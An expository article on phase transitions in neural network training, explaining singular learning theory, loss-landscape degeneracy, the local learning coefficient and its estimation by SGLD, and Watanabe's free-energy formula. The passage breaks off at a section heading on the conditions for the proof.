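# Phase transitions in neural network training and the geometry of the loss landscape

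## What counts as a phase transition in training?

Neural networks often improve in jumps. The network's error hardly changes for a long stretch of training, then falls sharply, and a new ability or internal structure appears at about the same time. Researchers call such a jump a phase transition, a term from physics for changes such as water freezing when its temperature passes a critical value. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed within Bayesian statistics, links these jumps to singularities, which are places where unusually many settings of the network's adjustable numbers perform equally well. A separate line of work explains the jumps by the path the training algorithm takes.

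In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) recorded a clear case. They trained a very small transformer, the kind of network that underlies current language models, on lists of 16 random numbers between 1 and 16. It had to return the first number unchanged, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The loss, which measures how badly the network predicts, barely fell between steps 50 and 150, then dropped quickly to about the lowest value the task allows. The step size was constant, so no change in the procedure set off the drop. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) had earlier found the same pattern when they trained BERT, a language model, to fill in the hidden entries of a matrix. BERT only copied its input during the plateau, but predicted the hidden entries accurately after the drop.

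The change inside the adding network was in its attention. An attention head gives each earlier position in a sequence a weight and passes information forward in proportion to those weights. The weights had no readable pattern before the drop, but afterward each output position drew mainly on the inputs it needed. On the plateau, the network already got the first number right, which takes only copying, and it tended to repeat itself for the rest.

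However, the share of attention on the right positions climbed gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and it had already risen noticeably while the loss was still flat. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the weights on those positions by 10 from the start, the network converged sooner, and when they multiplied them by 0.2 or 0.5, the plateau lasted much longer. So the slow growth of the attention pattern helps determine the plateau's length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that a sharp change in the loss need not mean an abrupt change in any single component. The timing of a drop is therefore weak evidence of which part of the network caused it.

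### The loss landscape

A network computes its output from its input and its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large language models have billions of them. Training changes the parameters to lower the training loss, the average error on the examples used for training. The test loss is the average error on examples not used for training. In the adding experiment the two losses are nearly equal, because every step used new examples. With a fixed dataset they can differ, as in grokking, where a network performs well on unseen data only long after it has fitted its training data.

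The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)).

Here θ is the list of parameters, L is the loss on the batch, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step length. Gopalani and Hu mainly used Adam, a variant that rescales the step separately for each parameter, and they report similar results with SGD.

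The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the network's parameters. It can be pictured as a surface whose height is the loss, but with as many horizontal directions as there are parameters. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) compares gradient descent with small steps to an overdamped marble on this surface, one with so much friction that it keeps no momentum. The random choice of batches adds jolts to the marble's motion.

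A critical point is a parameter setting at which the gradient of the loss is zero. At a minimum, the loss does not fall in any direction, while at a saddle point it falls in some directions and rises in others, as height does at a mountain pass. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, can usually be used to distinguish the two. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss surface along a set of perpendicular directions, positive where the surface bends upward and negative where it bends downward. An eigenvalue of zero is inconclusive, because the surface may be exactly flat in that direction or its height may change too slowly to affect the second derivative.

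Gradient descent moves slowly near a critical point because the gradient there is small, so saddle points are a plausible cause of plateaus. Farid cites measurements in which the loss surfaces of networks have far more saddle points than local minima.

### A network with two parameters

The smallest network that has a singularity multiplies its input by a number a and then by a number b:

f(x) = abx.

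Suppose that it has to learn the function y = sx, for some fixed slope s, and that the inputs have an average square of 1. Half the mean squared error is then

L(a, b) = ½(ab − s)².

We start with s = 0, where the network has to output zero for every input and the loss is ½a²b². The loss is zero when a = 0 or b = 0, so the solutions form two lines that cross at the origin. The crossing is a singularity, the only point near which the solution set doesn't look like a single smooth line.

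The loss also rises more slowly around the crossing than around other solutions. At the solution a = 1, b = 0, changing a doesn't affect the loss, but changing b by 0.1 raises it to 0.005. At the origin, changing either parameter alone doesn't affect the loss, and changing both by 0.1 raises it only to 0.00005, a hundred times less. The Hessian reflects this difference, with eigenvalues 0 and 1 at a = 1, b = 0 and two zero eigenvalues at the origin. A solution's degeneracy is this freedom to move the parameters while raising the loss very slowly or not at all. Singular learning theory measures it with a number called the local learning coefficient.

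Now let s be positive. The solutions form the curve ab = s, a hyperbola with two smooth branches and no crossing. They are still degenerate, since doubling a and halving b leaves the function unchanged, and the Hessian still has one zero eigenvalue at each solution. Some writers on singular learning theory call these points singularities too, because the gradient of the loss vanishes all along the curve. The origin, which was the most degenerate solution when s was 0, is now a saddle point where gradient descent can stall. It has loss s²/2 and eigenvalues s and −s. The loss falls if a and b move away from 0 with the same sign and rises if they do so with opposite signs.

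The one-parameter network g(x) = cx can represent exactly the same functions as abx, but it has only one solution for each target slope s, c = s, and its loss landscape is a parabola. The crossing and the saddle arise because abx encodes the slope as a product of two numbers.

*Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2006) covers a slightly larger case with one nonlinear hidden unit, whose output is v·tanh(w·x). If either v or the incoming weights w are zero, the other can take any value without changing the output. The settings that give the zero function again form a crossing set, vw = 0. On this set, the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to small changes in the parameters, has no inverse. Classical statistics needs that inverse for its standard results on the accuracy of estimates. A model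 is called singular if different parameters give the same function, so that the matrix is not invertible somewhere. Amari and colleagues also found that parameters that come close to the singular set during training move away from it only slowly, and they gave this as a cause of plateaus.

Large networks are also singular models, a result that *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) takes from Watanabe for many-layered networks. One reason can be seen in networks of ReLU units, which pass positive signals unchanged and block negative ones. Doubling all the weights into such a unit, including its bias, and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, describes the result in general terms: the parameter settings that fit the data equally well form continuous families, and the loss may rise only as a high power of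 the distance from them.

Noise may draw training towards the crossings within such families. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies gradient descent with added random noise on a class of losses that includes a²b². Suppose the parameters start on one of the two lines, away from the origin. Noise keeps pushing them slightly off the line. The valley around the line is steeper further from the crossing, so the slopes that push the parameters back towards the line also push them, on average, towards the crossing. This push towards the crossing grows without limit as they approach, and once they reach it they stay there. Larsson presents the calculation as heuristic, for very small learning rates and noise of equal strength in every direction. He proves a related convergence result for general losses, but it does not show that the training process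 itself converges to the motion he describes.

### Three meanings of the term

In physics, a phase transition happens when some quantity passes a critical value. The literature on neural networks uses the same term whether that quantity is training time, the amount of data, or a setting the experimenter chooses.

The drop in the adding network is a dynamical transition, which happens over training time within a single run while the architecture, data source and algorithm settings stay fixed. There is no standard formal definition, but *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses a workable one, in which a run makes a dynamical transition if it is near one critical point at some time, often visibly on a plateau, and later near another, with no other critical point in between.

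The best-known case in language models involves in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text in its input to better predict later text. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. These heads form during a short window of training, and Farid notes that a visible bump in the loss curve accompanies their formation.

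A Bayesian transition involves no training run at all. Bayesian learning begins with a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings that the statistician chooses before seeing data. The posterior is the distribution that results from reweighting the prior by how well each setting fits the n examples observed so far. In symbols, the posterior probability of a setting w is proportional to

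exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w),

where Lₙ is the average loss on the n examples (measured as a negative log-likelihood) and φ is the prior. There is one such distribution for each dataset, with no starting point and no path. What changes is n; the model, the prior and the source of the data stay fixed. A Bayesian transition occurs when, around some critical n, most of the probability shifts from one region of parameter space to another. The choice of prior matters here: as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) points out, a different prior can delay such a transition or remove it.

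Learning can change sharply with the amount of training data. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) traces this idea to work in the 1990s on the perceptron, a single artificial neuron. A perceptron trained on random patterns passes sharply from an unlearnable to a learnable regime when the ratio of examples to weights exceeds a critical value.

The remaining use of the term is for changes that occur as a researcher varies a training setting, such as the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). The researcher finds the trained network or the best parameters at each value of the setting and compares the results, keeping the data and architecture fixed and disregarding the path that training took. The network abx has a transition of this kind. With the penalty ½γ(a² + b²) added to the loss, the best slope is s − γ when γ is below s.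 When γ is s or greater, the best slope is zero, so the network outputs zero for every input.

In this example, the slope changes continuously but its rate of change jumps. Physicists call this a second-order transition. In a first-order transition, the slope itself jumps. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proves that competition between prediction error and model complexity in the training loss produces a second-order transition in networks with one hidden layer and a first-order transition in networks with more than one. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) cites studies in which a network's behaviour also changes rapidly as the learning rate or batch size varies.

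A result about one of these transitions does not apply to another without further argument. The weight-decay calculation for abx identifies the best parameters at each γ, but it does not show how long gradient descent takes to find them. In a run without weight decay, gradient descent can stall near the saddle at the origin before the loss drops, even though no setting has changed.

Chen and colleagues state that Bayesian and dynamical transitions need not be related. In their small network, the posterior moves from one arrangement of the weights to another as n passes roughly 600, but they never saw SGD make that move. A posterior spreads over the whole parameter space and can shift between distant regions, whereas gradient descent has to travel from one to the other and may meet a barrier on the way. They do conjecture that the transitions SGD makes have Bayesian counterparts. Larsson describes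 a similar gap between his own results, which concern small learning rates on a fixed dataset, and Watanabe's theory, which concerns what happens as the amount of data grows. There is still no rigorous connection between the two.

The central question is whether singularities explain when networks change during training, and in what order. Chen and colleagues favour an account in which learning starts at solutions with high loss and high degeneracy and moves to solutions with lower loss and less degeneracy. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, argue that saddle points govern the transitions. They report that in networks trained on handwritten digits, saddles induce transitions between models that encode different classes of digit. The first account attributes transitions to the amount of freedom around a solution,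 while the second attributes them to the directions that lead away from it. The two can overlap, since a saddle may itself be degenerate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* discusses both accounts and notes that the relation between saddle-to-saddle motion and the specialisation of attention heads is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

*learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it*, a LessWrong post, raises a more basic objection, that degeneracy in realistic learning problems is much stronger than singularities alone would predict. If that is right, a measured change in degeneracy during training could be real and informative without being caused by a singularity.

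## How is the degeneracy of a solution measured?

To measure the degeneracy of a solution, researchers take all nearby parameter settings whose loss is higher by less than some tolerance ε, and calculate how quickly the volume of this set shrinks as ε gets smaller. The volume shrinks more slowly around more degenerate solutions, where many changes to the parameters raise the loss only slightly.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, made this precise. They use the population loss L, which is the average loss over the whole source of data instead of over a finite training set. Let w* be a local minimum of L, and let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in a small ball around w* whose loss is below L(w*) + ε. As ε approaches zero,

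V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. A lower λ means more volume remains at small tolerances, so the solution is more degenerate. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). λ is also the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. Watanabe's original learning coefficient is the same exponent for the whole parameter space, and it equals the smallest LLC among the best solutions.

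### Four small landscapes

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1.

If the loss is w₁² and the second parameter has no effect, the settings with loss below ε fill a strip between w₁ = −√ε and w₁ = √ε. Inside the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the strip has area 4√ε, so λ = ½. Lowering ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the strip's area by only a factor of 10, compared with 100 for the disc.

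For the loss w₁²w₂², the settings form a cross around the two axes, where the product w₁w₂ lies between −√ε and √ε. The area of the cross inside the same square is

4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

The power of ε is again ½, but the area now also has a logarithmic factor, so λ = ½ and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the strip has area 0.04 and the cross about 0.22.

For a single parameter w with loss w⁴, the values with loss below ε fill an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼. The loss w² gives λ = ½. The quartic is flatter near its minimum, so for small ε a wider interval of values has loss below ε.

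The cross is the loss landscape of the network abx when its target slope is zero, apart from a factor of ½ in the loss. The crossing at the origin is more degenerate than the other solutions, but λ is ½ at all of them. Only the multiplicity differs. It is 2 at the crossing and 1 elsewhere, so a researcher could not detect the crossing from λ alone. At some other crossings, λ is lower than at the surrounding solutions. For example, the loss w₁²w₂²(w₁ + w₂)² is zero along three lines, and λ is ⅓ where they meet and ½ everywhere else on them.

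### Exact calculation

The LLC is easy to find when the loss above the minimum is a product of even powers of the parameters. A factor w^(2k) stays below ε on an interval whose length is proportional to ε^(1/(2k)). The flattest factor determines the LLC, so λ is the smallest 1/(2k) among the factors, and m is the number of factors that share this value.

Most losses are not products of this kind. However, Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a suitable change of coordinates can always turn them into one, a result known as resolution of singularities. One covers the neighbourhood of the solution with patches and writes the parameters in each patch in terms of new coordinates u₁, …, u_d, in which the loss above the minimum is u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d). The new coordinates also stretch or squeeze volumes, by a factor that behaves like u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d). To find the volume along one coordinate,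 one therefore integrates u^h from 0 to ε^(1/2k), which gives something proportional to ε^((h+1)/2k). It follows that

λ = the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j)

over all coordinates in all patches. Since the h's and k's are whole numbers, λ is always a fraction.

For the disc, let w₁ = u and w₂ = uv, so that v is the slope of a line through the origin and u is the position along it. The loss w₁² + w₂² becomes u²(1 + v²). The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it affects only the constant c. The change of coordinates multiplies areas by |u|, so h = 1 and k = 1, and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. The same substitution turns the three-line loss into u⁶v²(1 + v)². The coordinate u gives (1 + 1)/6 = ⅓, which is smaller than the ½ from each of the other two factors.

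In a regular model with d parameters, the loss is bowl-shaped around the true parameters, with positive curvature in every direction. The volume factor is then |u|^(d−1), so the LLC, λ, is always d/2. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the same patch-by-patch definition and includes a proof of this value. In a singular model, λ is lower than d/2 and depends on the data as well as the architecture.

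Finding the right coordinates for a particular model is hard. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finishes, but only for polynomials in two variables. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions. The bound agrees with a previously known value when the network has a single input. An earlier bound, which used only the smooth parts of the solution set, was sometimes far too high. Furman and Lau (2024) knew of no exact value for deep networks with nonlinear units when they wrote *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*.

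### What the Hessian misses

Many researchers have instead measured the flatness of a solution using the Hessian of the loss. Common measures are its trace (the sum of the eigenvalues), its largest eigenvalue, and its rank (the number of nonzero eigenvalues). The table compares some of these measures with the LLC at the origin of five two-parameter landscapes.

| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Trace | Rank | λ | m |
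|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100w₁² + w₂² | 200, 2 | 202 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 2, 0 | 2 | 1 | ¾ | 1 |
| w₁² | 2, 0 | 2 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 2 |

The third and fourth landscapes have the same Hessian, so no measure computed from it can distinguish them. The loss rises as the fourth power of w₂ in one and doesn't rise with w₂ in the other. Their LLCs differ because the quartic direction adds ¼ and the flat direction adds nothing. In the last two rows, the rank falls from 1 to 0 while λ stays the same.

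The trace and the largest eigenvalue can also change when λ does not. Making the bowl 100 times steeper in one direction raises the trace from 4 to 202 and turns the disc into an ellipse with a tenth of the area, but the area still shrinks in proportion to ε. The constant c therefore depends on the Hessian, and it distinguishes one minimum from another in regular models, where every minimum has the same λ. As ε approaches zero, the exponent λ matters more than c.

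Some earlier work measured degeneracy by the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which is the product of its eigenvalues. If any eigenvalue is zero, this logarithm is minus infinity. Lau and colleagues accept that the formula behind this measure can still be valid for a very mild kind of degeneracy, but argue that it fails for neural networks in general.

A second problem is that Hessian measures depend on how the parameters encode a function. Suppose the model f(x) = abx is trained to match a line of slope 1. At any solution, where ab = 1, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are 0 and a² + b². The trace is 2 at a = b = 1 but 100.01 at a = 10, b = 0.1, so the second solution counts as fifty times sharper even though both give the function f(x) = x. Rescaling the weights into and out of a ReLU unit also changes these measures without changing the function. Dinh and colleagues used this fact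 in 2017 to criticise the claim that flat minima generalise better.

The LLC of abx is ½ at both settings. More generally, Lau and colleagues prove that λ does not change under any smooth change of variables that has a smooth inverse. Near the solution, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. This can alter c and the volume at a fixed ε, but not the rate at which the volume shrinks as ε approaches 0.

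A change of variables can change the LLC if its inverse isn't smooth. Replacing w by u³ turns the loss w² into u⁶ and lowers λ from ½ to 1/6, because the inverse, a cube root, isn't smooth at zero. So the LLC depends on how a model encodes its functions, and a low LLC doesn't mean that the function is simple in any absolute sense. To show this, Lau and colleagues constructed a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1, which mixes a simple function and a random lookup table in the proportions w⁸ and 1 − w⁸. The lookup table has the lower λ, 1/16 compared with ½ for the simple function. They consider the example contrived and think that λ may track simplicity better in real networks, but they have no proof of this.

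### Estimation by sampling

Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate λ with a random walk around the solution, which visits each setting w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

Here Lₙ is the average loss on n examples. This distribution is a Bayesian posterior with two modifications. The inverse temperature β weakens the influence of the loss, and the term with γ keeps the walk near w*. The walk takes its steps using stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which works as follows.

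1. Start at w = w*.
2. Draw a random batch of examples and compute the gradient g of its loss.
3. Replace w by w − (η/2)[nβg + γ(w − w*)], and add Gaussian noise with variance η to every parameter. The number η is the step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, recording the batch loss each time.
5. Discard the early part of the record, called the burn-in, and average the rest.
6. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply the difference by nβ:

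λ̂ = nβ (average sampled loss − Lₙ(w*)).

The estimate is low if random disturbances hardly raise the loss. The factor nβ puts it on the same scale as λ. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the volume available at an excess loss of ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the walk weights it by exp(−nβε). The average excess loss under this distribution is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives λ.

A quadratic bowl with d parameters provides a check on the estimate. In a direction with curvature κ, the excess loss at distance x from the minimum is ½κx². Without the tether, the walk's position in that direction has variance 1/(nβκ), so the direction adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss. The curvature cancels because the walk stays closer to the minimum in steeper directions. Summing over all d directions and multiplying by nβ gives d/2, the exact value for a regular model.

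The user must choose β, γ, the step size and the length of the walk. β is usually set to 1/log n. Watanabe proved in 2013 that, for a walk confined to a bounded region, setting β proportional to 1/log n makes the estimate correct on average as n approaches infinity. The proof uses the fact that λ is also the coefficient of log n in the free energy. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000. A larger β would keep the walk at lower losses, closer to the limit in the definition, but it would also multiply any error in the measured loss by a larger number.

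The tether has a side effect, which the bowl makes visible. With γ included, a direction of curvature κ contributes

½ · nβκ/(nβκ + γ)

instead of ½. Steep directions count in full, and directions whose curvature is far below γ/(nβ) hardly count at all, even if they aren't exactly flat. Lau and colleagues estimated an LLC of around 1,000 for a network with 1.86 million parameters that recognises handwritten digits, where a regular model would have about 930,000. They used γ = 100 and 60,000 training examples. At those settings a direction with curvature 0.018 counts for only half its share, and many directions in a large network could be flatter than that without being degenerate in the exact sense. The low number shows that the network tolerates disturbances in most directions. It doesn't show that singularities are the reason.

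If the step size is too small, the walk doesn't spread far enough in the time available and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the walk diverge. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculated the upward error for the loss u², where λ is exactly ½. The expected estimate was 0.526 at one step size and 0.556 at twice that size.

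Lau and colleagues recommend checking that the recorded loss levels off before averaging starts, since even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. They also recommend computing how often a stricter sampling method would accept the same steps, and they aim for 90 to 95 per cent. Larger networks need smaller steps, and therefore more of them. Lau and colleagues took 10,000 steps of size 5 × 10⁻⁷ for their networks with about 1,000 parameters, and 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸ for those with about 100 million.

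### Tests on networks with known values

The first tests of the estimator against known values used models with only two parameters. As Furman and Lau pointed out, this left its accuracy on large networks unclear. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi made a harder test possible by publishing a formula for the exact learning coefficient of deep linear networks. These networks multiply their input by several matrices in a row and have no nonlinear units. The network abx is the smallest example. Deep linear networks can only represent linear functions, but their loss landscapes are highly degenerate.

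Lau and colleagues report that, for 545 randomly generated deep linear networks with roughly 1,000 to 100 million parameters, the estimates were close to Aoyagi's values across the whole range. They were also close when the walk started from a solution found by SGD, as it would in practice, instead of from the exact solution.

They also compared two sampling methods, without any training, on a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. One was SGLD, and the other was a slower method that uses the entire dataset at each step and corrects its numerical errors. The two methods agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that using small batches does little harm, although nobody knows the true λ of this network.

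Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all solutions, but the walks in the test on linear networks started from randomly chosen solutions, whose LLCs could be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, avoided this mismatch by generating solutions whose exact LLCs they could calculate. Some were typical and others were the most degenerate in the network.

Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. It was also sensitive to the step size. In the networks with 10 million parameters, a large share of the walks diverged at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero. RMSProp-SGLD, a variant that adapts the step to each parameter, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked solutions correctly more often, but its estimates were too high at typical solutions. Exact values for typical solutions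 take a lot of computation, so that part of the test stopped at about 10,000 parameters.

No theorem explains why the method works as well as it does. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that existing proofs of convergence for SGLD assume that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly, and that deep linear networks violate this assumption. The loss of an N-layer network of this kind is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the gradient grows faster than the distance from the solution. Watanabe's theorem doesn't provide the missing proof, because the tether makes the walk less likely to leave the region but doesn't confine it. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the tethered estimate still converges to the LLC for suitable values of γ.

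### Sensitive settings and negative estimates

Absolute values are hard to compare across experiments because different experiments need different settings. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments, which varied because the walks needed retuning to stay stable. Chen and colleagues set the step size by hand for each group of critical points with similar loss in their small network.

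The usual reply is that relative values are enough. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. They fixed the sampling settings within each series of runs and compared the estimates only with each other. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Relying on relative values is reasonable as long as the errors are similar for all the networks compared. They may not be, because in the linear networks the error of plain SGLD depended on how degenerate the solution was, and degeneracy is what differs between the networks being compared.

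A better sampler helps somewhat. Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured single attention heads in a four-layer transformer during training. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves and plain SGLD didn't. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD failed outright, whereas SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number. The true values are unknown here, so the comparison tests stability, not accuracy.

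Some estimates are negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. This can happen when the walk reaches a region with lower loss than its starting point. Chen and colleagues saw this at critical points with high loss, where a badly chosen step size let the walk drop into a different phase. Smaller steps prevent this but require longer walks. A stronger tether also prevents it, but if γ is too large, the walk mostly reflects the tether rather than the loss.

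Errors in the measured loss matter most for very degenerate solutions, because the average loss there rises by only λ/(nβ), which is about 0.000014 for λ = 1 and a million examples. An error of that size in the loss at w* would turn an estimate of 1 into 0 or 2. Chen and colleagues report 0.000 as one of their estimates.

### Checkpoints in the middle of training

Researchers who study transitions want to follow the LLC through training, but its definition fails at most checkpoints because they are not local minima. If some settings near w* have lower loss than w*, as also happens at saddle points, the volume V(ε) doesn't shrink to zero as ε does, so there is no exponent to measure.

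The estimator still returns a number at such a checkpoint. Cai worked out what it is when the loss is a straight slope with gradient g and no curvature. The walk slides downhill until the tether holds it, at an average distance of nβ‖g‖/γ from the start. The loss there is lower than at the start, and the expected estimate is

−(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

This is negative, can be very large, and has nothing to do with degeneracy. When Cai trained five networks on images of handwritten digits, the average estimate after the first pass through the data was −3,161. It became positive only after the eighth pass, then reached 253 at the 40th and 373 at the 100th. Keeping the sampling settings fixed does not solve this problem, because the slope changes during training.

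The result also depends on which loss one subtracts, and two reasonable choices gave opposite trends. When Cai repeated the calculation with the lowest loss seen along each walk instead of the loss at the checkpoint, the estimate fell throughout training, from 235 to 117 to 91 at the same three points.

Using the variance of the loss along the walk instead of its average avoids subtracting a baseline, because adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the variance of the sampled loss is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying it by (nβ)² gives λ. Toru Imai proposed this estimator in 2019 and proved that it converges to the learning coefficient under the usual assumptions of the theory.

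In the variance method, measuring the loss on small batches inflates the variance, because different batches give different losses at the same parameter setting. To correct for this, Cai proposes measuring the loss on several fresh batches at each recorded step, without moving the parameters. The spread among these measurements comes from batch noise alone, so one can estimate how much the noise adds to the variance and subtract it.

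Cai first tested this on the loss u² with artificial noise. The true λ is 0.5, but the finite step size should raise the estimate to 0.554. The uncorrected variance gave 6.83 and the corrected one gave 0.576. For u²v², which also has λ = 0.5 but has multiplicity 2, the corrected estimate was 0.431, close to the calculated value of 0.425 for a walk at that temperature. The shortfall from 0.5 comes from the logarithm in the volume law and shrinks very slowly as the inverse temperature nβ grows. By Cai's formula, getting within 0.01 of the true value with the same tether would take an nβ of about 10⁴¹. No dataset is large enough for that, so the estimate will be too low at crossings of this kind even with perfect sampling.

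Correcting for batch noise changed the shape of the variance curve in the digit networks. Between the 40th and the 100th pass, the uncorrected variance fell in all five networks, while the corrected variance rose after reaching its minimum between the 37th and 49th pass. At the 40th pass, batch noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance. The corrected variance dipped and then rose in 19 of 20 combinations of network and tether strength.

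However, the correction removes only the noise from measuring the loss, not errors in the walk. A slope also still contributes the same amount as before, but with a positive sign. The later rise disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the fluctuations, so it may reflect the landscape's slope rather than its degeneracy. The results come from one type of small network.

### Language models with billions of parameters

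The largest models with published LLC estimates covered here belong to Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The true values are unknown, so they used compression as an independent check.

Their argument uses quantisation, which rounds each parameter to one of a limited number of values. If a solution has a lot of room around it, coarse rounding should do little damage. To keep the loss within ε, a cell of the rounding grid should have no more volume than the region of low loss. With d parameters, this gives about

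(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

bits per parameter, so a model with a higher LLC should need finer rounding. The step is informal, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still stick out of a long, thin region.

For each checkpoint, Urdshals and colleagues found the smallest number of allowed values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. This number rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC over much of training, with R² = 0.98 for the models in their main comparison. They left some checkpoints out of the fits.

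The two measurements have little in common, so their agreement is encouraging, but the R² makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Both quantities increase during training, and any two quantities that do so will be strongly correlated. A loss increase of 0.5 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by roughly 40 per cent, so it is also far from the small-ε limit in which λ has its exact meaning. Other thresholds gave similar results. Urdshals and colleagues expect a gap between their estimates and the true values, and they name this and the sensitivity to sampling settings as the method's main limitations.

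## Why does Bayesian learning jump between solutions?

In Bayesian learning, the probability of a region of parameter space depends on how well its best settings fit the data and on how much volume around them has nearly the same loss. The effect of fit grows in proportion to the number of examples n, and the effect of volume only to log n. A region with a mediocre fit and a lot of volume can therefore have most of the posterior probability when data are scarce, then lose it to a better-fitting region as n grows. Watanabe's free energy formula describes this trade-off in terms of the loss L and the local learning coefficient λ.

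### The free energy of a region

The evidence for a region W is

Zₙ(W) = ∫_W exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

The exponential is the probability of the n observed examples under the setting w, and φ(w) is the prior. The free energy of the region is Fₙ(W) = −log Zₙ(W), so more evidence means lower free energy. The posterior odds between two regions α and β depend only on the difference in free energy:

P(α)/P(β) = exp(Fₙ(β) − Fₙ(α)).

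If two regions differ in free energy by 3, the posterior odds favor the lower one by about 20 to 1, and a difference of 10 raises the odds to about 22,000 to 1. Unless the lowest free energies are nearly equal, one region holds almost the whole posterior. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, splits the parameter space into K regions and shows that the free energy of the whole space is within log K of the lowest free energy among them.

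### From volume to free energy

A rough argument gives the formula. Let w* be the best setting in W, and ignore sampling noise, so that Lₙ equals the population loss L. Then

Zₙ(W) = exp(−nL(w*)) ∫_W exp(−n[L(w) − L(w*)]) φ(w) dw.

The exponential inside the integral is close to 1 where the excess loss is well below 1/n and close to 0 where it is well above. The integral is therefore roughly the prior density near w* times V(1/n), the volume of settings whose excess loss is below 1/n. By the volume law that defines λ and its multiplicity m, V(1/n) is about c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm of everything gives

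Fₙ(W) ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant.

For the one-parameter loss w², where λ = ½, the exact integral of exp(−nw²) is about 1.77/√n, while the approximation V(1/n) is 2/√n. The approximation has the correct power of n, but its constant is slightly too large.

The second term arises because the posterior concentrates on parameters with lower excess loss as the amount of data grows. Each doubling of n halves the allowed excess loss, which multiplies the remaining parameter volume by 2^(−λ) and adds λ log 2 to the free energy.

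### The conditions for the proof

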